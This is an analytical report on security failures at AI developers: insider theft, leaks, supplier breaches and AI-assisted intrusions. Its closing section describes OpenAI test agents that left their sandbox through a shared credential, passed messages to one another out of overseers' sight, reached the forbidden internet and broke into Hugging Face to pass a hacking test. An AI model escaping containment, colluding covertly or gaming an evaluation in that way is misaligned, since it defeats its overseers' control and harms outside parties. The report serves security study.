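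Filters cannot stop an engineer from leaving with secrets he remembers. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. He was wrong if he meant that an engineer may reveal any secret he remembers.

The nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected older cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). One of their lessons is that organisations should not assume people will read warning signs correctly. Before Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, the FBI had seen his emails to an extremist preacher. An investigator looked at his personnel file, found favourable reviews and concluded that Hasan was doing research. Google made a similar mistake in its inquiry into Ding,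 accepting a reassuring document instead of searching further.

Another lesson is that insiders know the defences. Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He took it in amounts small enough to pass as the losses the plant's accounts allowed for. Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on background checks, partly because criminals can coerce honest employees. In 2004 robbers took about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast after holding the families of two bank officials hostage.

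The cases show that an employee can pass every check and still do great damage later. They cannot show how often checks succeed, because a collection of failures does not include the thieves whom background checks kept out.

### What AI developers could do about it

Two papers from 2026 treat insiders as a serious problem for AI developers. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) name insiders and misbehaviour by the models themselves as the two main threats from models that companies use internally. An unreleased model is worth stealing, and it can help a malicious employee do more harm. They propose that companies report to regulators how they vet and monitor staff, how many people have each level of access, and how often employees break security rules. They recommend keeping these reports confidential because a thief could use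 them as a guide. They acknowledge that their proposals on insiders go beyond what companies now do.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It lists vetting people who have access to sensitive AI capabilities as a priority for governments and companies to address together, but the participants did not rate vetting among the ten most important priorities. Although this ranking reflects the opinions of a small group, it is a reason to doubt that vetting is the obvious first remedy.

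A check before hiring would probably not have stopped Ding. Google hired him in 2019, more than a year before his earliest known contact with the recruiter, so he may not yet have had a plan to discover. Repeated checks would have had a better chance, especially if they included a search for outside directorships, though Ding was willing to lie when an investigator asked him directly.

Vetting also does harm, and some groups bear more of it than others. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people born in China, one of whom is a thief, and its screening catches every thief but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest staff. It will flag about 51 people and treat 50 of them unjustly. Some of those people will leave, and some potential applicants will hear about it and never apply, so the laboratory will lose researchers whom its competitors are glad to hire.

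Under the China Initiative, which began during Donald Trump's first term, the US Justice Department brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. In one case, a judge acquitted the scientist Anming Hu because there was no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA. His lawyer said that the FBI had been looking for Chinese espionage and had "concocted a crime", according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. In Ding's case, by contrast, the evidence of theft was strong. His lawyers claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but the judge rejected this claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

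Nationality is a poor guide to which employees will steal secrets. Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight secret hacking techniques from an American defence contractor between 2022 and 2025, according to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Screening focused on employees from China would have given the contractor no reason to examine him.

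Dividing research into compartments, so that each team sees only its own part, is fairer because it applies to everyone. It would also limit what any one thief could take. But engineers often find a fault or an improvement by reading another team's work, and according to the RAND study of AI methods, many training techniques are of little use until people across the company can apply them. Compartments would slow research every day, even though most employees would never have stolen anything. That delay is easiest to justify for a few very valuable things that few people need, such as a complete set of model weights, and hardest to justify for the working documents that Ding copied.

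The less disruptive improvements available to Google involved monitoring employees' actions. Checking why an employee's badge and laptop were on different continents, or searching an employee's past transfers after a first violation, would have affected very few honest people. Google managed such a search within about a week of receiving the tip.

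## OpenAI's wide internal access, staff warnings and a hidden recorder

Google had a policy of limiting its most sensitive documents to employees whose work involved them, but OpenAI let its staff see much of one another's work. Some OpenAI employees thought this was dangerous.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The hacker read a forum where employees discussed their latest technology and took details of how OpenAI designed its AI, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. Their reasons were that the hacker had taken nothing about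 customers or partners and that, as far as they knew, this was a private person whom nothing linked to another country's government.

The reason about customers is stronger, since the main purpose of disclosing a breach is usually to let people whose data has leaked protect themselves. But a private thief can sell secrets to anyone, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to find out who the hacker was.

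Jackson's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024) reports that OpenAI later said it had found and fixed the underlying issue. It is not publicly known how the hacker got in. According to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026, the stolen details concerned GPT-4, and OpenAI said the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company. If both statements are right, every employee could read those details of GPT-4, and so could anyone who took over an employee's account. Smaller channels would probably have reduced the loss, though they would not have kept the hacker out.

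### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI after it had told its board about the forum intrusion, and worked on preventing serious harm from future AI. In 2023 he wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members later that year. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

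OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company told him it was for leaking other information, but that the dismissal was politically motivated. According to Jackson, he said he was fired after raising security concerns with the board. An OpenAI spokesperson said those concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed his description of the company's security. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists.

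Both sides agree that OpenAI accused him of a leak, but they disagree about whether it was the real reason for his dismissal, and the public evidence does not settle the question. Even if the dismissal was justified, colleagues who knew only that he had warned the board and then lost his job might have kept their own warnings to themselves.

### What employees could see

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that other employees besides Aschenbrenner had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

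Much of the criticism was about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store (a monorepo). Anyone who could open it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Three of the five people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the sandboxes where researchers tested models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had made them less secure.

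The monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some intruders. An AI agent can now search that much material quickly, which makes the old weakness of wide internal access more dangerous, even if a person plans and carries out the theft.

The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and got into some internal systems, including the monorepo. This is stronger evidence that outsiders could reach the code than the staff's predictions were, though it does not establish how much a thief could have learned there.

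OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not hold all of its code, the weights or other critical details of its models. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviewed its internal tools regularly, under Dane Stuckey, a chief information security officer who joined in October 2024. This does not contradict the critics' claim that employees could see many projects in one place. The dispute is mostly about how valuable the contents were, which outsiders cannot check.

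In August 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources. On 3 November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint" and more than quadrupled its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws. Exceptional reports can now earn up to $172,000, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). Independent researchers had complained that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports, while OpenAI said it had acted immediately, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

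### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, a specialist team searching one of OpenAI's executive conference rooms for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television. OpenAI called the FBI. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company's product team in July 2025, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

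Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* reports that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

The criminal complaint alleges that cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, though he was not authorised to use it or attend meetings there. The room had no camera when the recorder was hidden there. OpenAI installed one after finding the device, and the FBI says it filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder, as The Korea Times reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

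Prosecutors date the installation to 28 September, two days before the search. But they later said his personal computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If so, someone had been recording for weeks before the search team found anything.

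According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder and encrypt its contents. They say he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex. It adds that he allegedly asked about a visit by Saudi communications ministry officials on 9 September and any internal messages connected with it.

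Even if all this is true, AI was probably convenient rather than necessary. People built hidden recorders before chatbots existed, and an employee can find a meeting on a calendar or ask a colleague about it, though a colleague might have wondered why a product engineer wanted to know. What he could learn from Codex also depended on which documents and messages OpenAI had decided to let it search for an ordinary employee.

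Nobody has charged Alfozan with espionage or stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people in the Saudi government and with a member of the royal family who urged him to join a Saudi AI project, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers deny any covert ties to the Saudi government and point out that he had an interview for American citizenship on 6 November, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). In October prosecutors left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both.

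In November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. The following week, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, but the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports. Prosecutors have since asked the court to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

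OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But a microphone in a meeting room captures conversation, and prosecutors say that executives often discussed unpublished research and the company's technical progress in that room. Some training techniques are simple enough to explain aloud, according to the RAND study of AI methods, so a thief might not need the code.

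Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery of the recorder did not surprise them, but the case does little to confirm their warnings about wide internal access. Dividing up the monorepo would not have stopped somebody from hiding a microphone, but a better lock or an earlier camera might have. Those warnings fit the 2023 forum intrusion and the Hacktron break-in much better. This time OpenAI searched the room before anyone had reported a theft and then went to the FBI, which it had not done in 2023.

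### Does competition produce weak security?

Critics say OpenAI neglected security because it was racing its rivals. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. The argument is plausible, but competition also gives labs a reason to improve security.

Suppose a protection would delay a new model by a month and remove a 10 per cent chance of theft. For a company without close rivals, the delay might cost $2 million and the theft $50 million. The expected loss from theft is then $5 million, so the protection is worth having. If rivals would win customers during the delay, it might cost $10 million, which is more than the protection would save. But rivals also make secrets more valuable. If the theft would now cost $150 million, the expected loss is $15 million and the protection is worth having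 again. Competition weakens security only if it raises the cost of delay by more than it raises the expected loss from theft, or if managers consider the cost of delay and overlook the risk of theft. They may well do this, because they notice a late release immediately but may never find out about a theft.

A theft might also harm the country, and the company would not pay for that harm. This gives it a reason to spend less on security than would be best for the public, even if it had no rivals.

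The best evidence for the critics' view would be dated records showing which protections staff proposed, how much delay they expected, and why managers refused. It would also help to know whether refusals became more common when a rival was about to release a model. Some of the emails reported in September 2026 are fairly close to such records, because executives answered a request for better monitoring of tests by saying that the models had to come out on time. But a deadline may come from a promise to investors or a manager's optimism rather than from a rival.

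According to the five people, the complaints began before ChatGPT, whose success greatly intensified the commercial race. Wide access may therefore have started as the ordinary habit of a small research organisation rather than as a result of competition. Competition could still explain why OpenAI was slow to change it as the company grew. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, blames both, describing a research lab that grew very quickly and concentrated on beating its competitors.

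Comparing companies would help to separate these explanations. If laboratories in the same race had clearly different levels of security, the race could not explain the difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, told The New York Times that the company's trouble with its models was partly specific to OpenAI, but that other AI companies were not much better. That is one person's impression, and nobody has published a comparison good enough to test it. Equifax and Microsoft both put off security work without being in an AI race, which is a reason not to attribute too much to the race.

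The reassignment of engineers in August 2026 suggests that managers had a choice about security, even though competition made it harder to prioritise. OpenAI's rivals were no less of a threat in August than in June, but the company had just suffered a public failure and federal officials were asking about it. If Reuters's single source is right, OpenAI could then spare a quarter of its production engineers for security.

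### How much weight former staff can bear

Insiders can establish facts that outsiders cannot easily see, such as whether someone gave a warning, when, and who received it. The claims about the monorepo are especially credible because OpenAI, in its reply, accepted that the monorepo existed and disputed what it contained.

The same witnesses are less reliable on why leaders acted as they did. An employee may take the rejection of a proposal to mean that the manager does not care, even if the manager weighed it against other security work and chose that instead. Former employees may also know little about what changed after they left. People with complaints have more reason to call a journalist than people who thought the controls adequate, so five critics' accounts cannot show how common their opinion was. OpenAI's spokespeople have an interest in defending the company, so dated documents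 would be better evidence than further statements from either side.

### Why laboratories keep research open

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. Many AI researchers come from universities, where people routinely share unfinished work, and a laboratory that restricted them to their own area of work would lose some of them to competitors.

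Shared code also saves work. If a training run fails overnight, an engineer who can search the whole codebase may find that another team has already fixed the same fault. Without access, the engineer would have to know which team to ask and wait until morning for a reply. If more people can read the code, they may also notice more security flaws.

These benefits are real, but hard to measure. A company may never learn which discoveries it lost by restricting its code, or whether someone stole code it left open. As at Google, restrictions are easiest to justify for things that few employees need, such as the information that Alfozan allegedly looked for. Very few engineers need to know when a foreign minister is coming to the office.

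## Publishing mistakes and compromised outside software at Anthropic and OpenAI

Ding copied Google's files deliberately, and prosecutors say Alfozan hid his recorder deliberately. In March 2026, by contrast, Anthropic accidentally published confidential material twice in a week. Later that year, outsiders got into both OpenAI and Anthropic through weaknesses in other organisations' software. No model under test contributed to any of these incidents.

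### Drafts in a public store

On 26 March Fortune told Anthropic that anyone could read nearly 3,000 unpublished files connected with Anthropic's website. Anthropic kept the files in an outside company's content management system, a program for preparing and publishing web pages. According to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026), the system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. It didn't require a login, so anyone who knew how to request the files could get them. Anthropic removed public access after Fortune's warning.

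Most of the files seemed to be leftover images and banners. The files also included a draft announcement of Mythos, which Anthropic called its most capable model so far, details of a private retreat for European chief executives, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic said the material did not involve customer data or its core infrastructure. Mythos would not have stayed secret much longer, since Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), dated 10 April, refers to a preview of the model that the company had announced that week.

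Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that Claude and its other AI tools were not involved. This is believable, since people can forget privacy settings whether or not they use AI. But nearly 3,000 exposed files are hard to explain as separate mistakes. It is more likely that some of the people who uploaded them did not know the system made files public, or did not think this mattered for files such as banners, and then put confidential drafts in the same place.

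Because files were public by default, an employee who forgot to change the setting exposed a draft, and nothing looked wrong. If files had been private by default, the same mistake would have left a picture missing from a published page, and a colleague would soon have noticed. Anthropic also lacked an effective outside check. A program that regularly tried to fetch its drafts without logging in could have found the problem before Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at Cambridge, to examine the store. Forgetting the setting was a human error, but Anthropic had also decided to keep confidential drafts in a system that made files public by default.

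### The source code of Claude Code

Five days later, on 31 March, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on npm, a public service for downloading software. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file developers use to trace faults in a finished program back to the code they originally wrote. The file exposed all of the original code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files.

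People copied the code to other sites within hours. GitHub removed thousands of copies at Anthropic's request, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). But programmers had rewritten the code or translated it into other programming languages, which kept its design effectively public, according to IANS's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026).

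The leaked code was for the "harness", the software around a model that gives it instructions for using other programs and sets some of the limits on its behaviour. The leak did not include the model's weights, customers' data or credentials. Competitors could study the code to improve their own products, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026), and it also revealed at least eight unreleased features. This leak was probably more damaging than the loss of the drafts, because Anthropic already planned to announce Mythos but had no plans to publish the harness.

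Anthropic again cited human error and said there had been no security breach. An accidental disclosure is still a security incident, even though nobody broke in. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that releasing a new version involved a few manual steps and that the team had got one wrong. In ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, he says that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and blames the process, the culture or the infrastructure. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, attributed the leak to "process errors" connected with a very rapid release cycle, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*.

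Some outsiders first suspected a bug in Bun, a programming tool that Anthropic used. According to AkitaOnRails (2026), Bun's creator replied that the bug affected a different part of the tool. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied it. If staff did follow the safeguards, they were not enough to keep half a million lines of confidential code from being released.

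No automatic check inspected the finished package. A short program could have listed the package's contents just before publication and stopped the release if it found a source map, regardless of what the person releasing it had forgotten.

Without such a program, frequent releases make a leak much more likely. If a careful employee gets a vital step wrong once in 500 releases, a team that releases monthly has about a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a year, and a team that releases daily has about 52 per cent. Smith is therefore probably right that the pace contributed, but the pace mattered only because each release still depended on somebody's care. Anthropic could have kept the same pace and automated the check.

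Anthropic also had a specific warning. In February 2025 an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in a similar way, and Anthropic took the code down. After the second leak, 13 months later, Anthropic improved the automation. The same improvements after the first leak would probably have prevented the second. Criticism of this lapse is therefore harder to dismiss as hindsight than criticism of the one with the drafts, for which no earlier warning is publicly known.

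Cherny's response was much more useful than Equifax's firing of the manager who had not forwarded an email, because it led to a repair. But blaming "the process" can explain as little as blaming "human error" if nobody has the job of changing the process.

### A poisoned library at OpenAI

Software companies usually build on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that others maintain and often give away. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP distributed 84 malicious packages connected with TanStack, a family of free libraries for building websites, according to *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* reports that the attackers had taken over the project's own release system. A developer who checked that a package came from TanStack would therefore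 have found nothing wrong.

The malicious code reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), the attackers entered some of the internal code repositories these employees could access and took a limited amount of credential material. The company found no evidence that they had accessed customers' data, used the stolen credentials or altered its software.

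Those code stores also held certificates that OpenAI used to sign its apps. Computers use these signatures to check that an app is genuine, so anyone who stole a certificate could try to pass off malicious software as ChatGPT. OpenAI isolated the two devices, replaced the credentials in the affected stores, temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside forensic firm. It also began signing all its apps with new certificates and told Mac users to update by 12 June.

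OpenAI did not cancel the old Mac certificate at once, because that might have stopped people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. Instead, it arranged for Apple's approval system to reject any new software signed with the old certificate, so that a Mac would block a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. This was a sensible compromise for a month, whereas Microsoft had left its old signing key working for two years without comparable protection.

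According to OpenAI, the infection was preventable. In response to an earlier attack through another library, Axios, the company had begun introducing new protections in stages. These included a setting that temporarily blocks newly published packages, which gives other people time to discover whether they are malicious. The two employees' devices did not have the protections yet.

So OpenAI had understood the danger and chosen a suitable remedy, but had not finished applying it. Whether the delay was negligent depends on how long the company had been working on the change and how many devices still needed it, and its statement gives neither figure. Introducing the change gradually can be sensible, because a faulty setting applied everywhere at once could stop all the engineers from working. But it would have made sense to start with the devices that could access signing certificates.

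Even if the two employees needed the code repositories for their work, they may not have needed the certificates. The same infection would have done less damage if OpenAI had kept the certificates in a separate system that ordinary devices could not reach.

A rule that everyone must wait a week before installing new versions protects against poisoned libraries, but it also leaves known flaws unfixed for that week. Equifax lost its data because it installed a fix too late, the opposite of the problem at OpenAI, where two devices accepted a new package too early. Companies need a way to make exceptions for urgent fixes, and someone has to decide quickly which fixes are urgent.

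### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

On 26 October The Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, had got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral had used AI agents to find flaws in sales and administrative software that Anthropic bought from other companies. It gained access to transcripts of meetings, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

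Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic emphasised what stayed safe, but its statement is compatible with Cathedral's account of what it had read. Messages about advanced models could be valuable to a competitor even without the code.

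Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it in early October, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic also told federal officials and kept the affected services switched off until the suppliers confirmed the repairs.

Cathedral ran the test under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for weaknesses and pays for what they find. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the test authorised. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

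Anthropic's reported complaint is therefore more about what Cathedral did once inside and what it disclosed afterwards than about the attempt to get in. A complete record of what the agents opened would do much to settle it. A company that invites outsiders to test its own systems also cannot normally give them permission to test its suppliers' systems. Cathedral responsibly told the suppliers about the flaws, but it is unclear whether they had agreed to the test beforehand.

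Anthropic and Cathedral both had a stake in how the story was told. Anthropic was preparing to go public. Cathedral, which has raised $160 million from investors, sells security services to businesses and the US government, so it benefits from a frightening report. Its founders include former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. An anonymous senior official worried that Chinese hackers could do the same, but this is not entirely independent support for Cathedral because the administration was working with the company.

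Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He said Cathedral had found "something big" and that Anthropic could have done much better, though he also called connections to outside software a serious problem for every company. His opinion deserves more weight than either company's because he was judging the evidence for a newspaper. But in the published accounts he did not say which precaution Anthropic had omitted, so its failure is hard to compare with those of Equifax or Microsoft.

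### Why a supplier's weakness is also the customer's concern

Anthropic cannot repair a supplier's program, but as the customer it decides how much an intruder can reach through that program. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs is therefore only partly right when he says in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* that "security maturity is capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with" and that no in-house engineering can change that.

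Suppose a company buys a scheduling program. The program needs to see when people are free, but during installation it also requests permission to read all calendar entries and messages, and a busy administrator agrees. A year later, an intruder exploits a flaw in the program and reads the messages. The supplier is responsible for the flaw, but if the administrator had refused the extra permissions, the intruder would have learned only when people were free. By the counterfactual test, both the flaw and the permissions are causes of the loss.

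This is least privilege applied to a supplier instead of an employee. It is often harder to apply to suppliers, because some products offer only a choice between wide access and none. A large customer can press for better options or buy from a competitor. Monitoring also helps, and it doesn't depend on the supplier's cooperation. It can flag unusual behaviour, such as a meeting program downloading thousands of salary records, whatever flaw caused it.

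Choosing a supplier carefully gives only limited protection. Buyers can ask about past incidents and independent tests, but they rarely see the code, and even a well-run supplier can have a serious flaw. Free libraries like TanStack often come with no contract and nobody to ask, so companies that use them must rely mainly on their own precautions, such as the delay on new packages.

A laboratory's internal safeguards do little to protect data that a supplier holds on its own computers. Hackers stole data from Mercor, which supplies training data to both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill*. Better monitoring inside the two laboratories would not have prevented the theft; they could only have given Mercor less data or required better protection in the contract. Outside companies can also expose a laboratory's models. Stone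 reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos leak hands enterprises a timely warning* that a private Discord group reached the preview of Mythos through an outside company's systems on the day of its release. Laboratories also use outside partners for safety tests, as Anthropic does with Irregular, so a mistake in a partner's test environment can affect the laboratory too.

Infobae describes each AI laboratory as two companies, one that builds models behind the security of a bank vault and another that pays salaries and sends messages with the same tools as a shoe factory. This difference helps to explain why Cathedral failed for several days against Anthropic's own software and then succeeded through its suppliers' software. But the two sides are less separate than the comparison suggests. Staff discuss the models on Slack, so some of the laboratory's research secrets are in ordinary office software.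 At OpenAI, the researchers from Hacktron started from a public forum for developers and reached the internal code.

Infobae also argues that office software is weak because of a trade-off rather than carelessness, since securing the sales system takes time away from work on the next model. That assumes the same engineers do both jobs. A laboratory can hire office security specialists who would never have trained a model. The cost is then mainly money, which Anthropic and OpenAI can raise more easily than most companies.

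### What changes when the attacker uses AI

Cathedral's researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then brought in agents and changed the target to the suppliers' software, which the agents broke into in 12 hours. The suppliers' software may have been easier to break into, so this result does not show how much the agents added. To measure that, Cathedral would have had to test people and agents on the same programs.

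There is better reason to think AI makes such attacks cheaper. In its April advice, Anthropic said that models were rapidly reducing the time, skill and resources needed to find and exploit flaws. Hacktron's three researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI to get into OpenAI in under 72 hours, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

AI agents' ability to search quickly for flaws matters most to companies with many suppliers. Suppose a laboratory connects 100 outside programs to its systems, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that an intruder could find. A human team with time to examine five of them has about a 5 per cent chance of finding a way in, while agents that can examine all 100 have about a 63 per cent chance. The laboratory can no longer rely on attackers running out of time, even though its suppliers are no less secure than before. Nolan notes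 that AI tools, including Claude Code, also make publishing mistakes much easier to find, such as files that a company has left open by accident.

The agents' capability therefore probably helped Cathedral get in faster, and Cathedral might not have got in at all without it. But the agents were doing what Cathedral had asked, so an unwanted disposition isn't needed to explain their behaviour. Anthropic did not control where they ran or what instructions they were given. For a company trying to prevent the next intrusion, such agents are like an attacker's other tools, and the useful questions are still about permissions and monitoring. Laboratories do have some influence over attackers who use their products, as Hacktron did, because they can train their models to refuse such work or limit who may use the most capable ones.

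Faster attacks also leave less time to respond. Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access on the day its monitoring detected the activity. That compares very well with the 76 days that thieves spent inside Equifax's systems, but it was still too late to protect the salaries and messages. A system that automatically suspended a supplier's program when it began reading unusual records could react within minutes. It would also sometimes interrupt essential work, such as payroll the day before payday, so a company would have to decide which programs could be suspended.

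## OpenAI from May to July 2026, and the warnings missed before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox through an internal service they shared and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass a hacking test. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so its staff could have switched them off. In the seven weeks before the break-in, several employees saw signs that something was wrong.

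Most of the evidence about what those employees knew comes from OpenAI. On 26 August, the company published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which ends with a table of events timed to the minute, and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examines what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the events of May, the quality of the safeguards and the company's own response, so OpenAI is almost the only source on the human decisions. Its admissions are believable because they embarrass it, but it also chose what to leave out.

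### How OpenAI set up the tests

OpenAI deliberately left an opening in the sandbox. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them request it from Artifactory, a program it ran on its own computers to fetch software packages from the internet and keep copies. In many training runs and tests, the agents were not supposed to reach the internet themselves or communicate with one another.

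Many of these separate jobs used the same Artifactory credential by design. It let agents install packages, but it also let them leave files where other agents could read them, so at first they could leave each other messages without bypassing any security controls. Under the principle of least privilege, each job would have had its own credential that only allowed it to fetch packages.

Some of the tasks were also impossible. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete from documents on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get the documents through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file about proteins. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and they gradually came to use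 Artifactory as a message board.

ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running in July, also contained impossible tasks. Each of its 898 tasks asks an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's scoring did not check which flaw an agent had used, so models could have passed some of the impossible tasks by exploiting a different flaw.

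Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Part of the reason is probably that an agent can stop once it solves its task, whereas one that cannot solve it may keep searching for days. OpenAI had also given some agents a much larger reasoning budget than its customers get. The persistence came from the models, but people chose the tasks and the budgets, and OpenAI's earlier results already showed which tasks no model had solved.

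OpenAI had a good reason to keep some of these tasks. A test of maximum skill needs problems that earlier models could not solve, or it will not show that a new model is better. But the company could have limited how long agents worked on them, or given agents a way to report that a task seemed impossible and then stop.

### The team that noticed in late May

By 26 May, agents had found a way to make Artifactory fetch web pages for them. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

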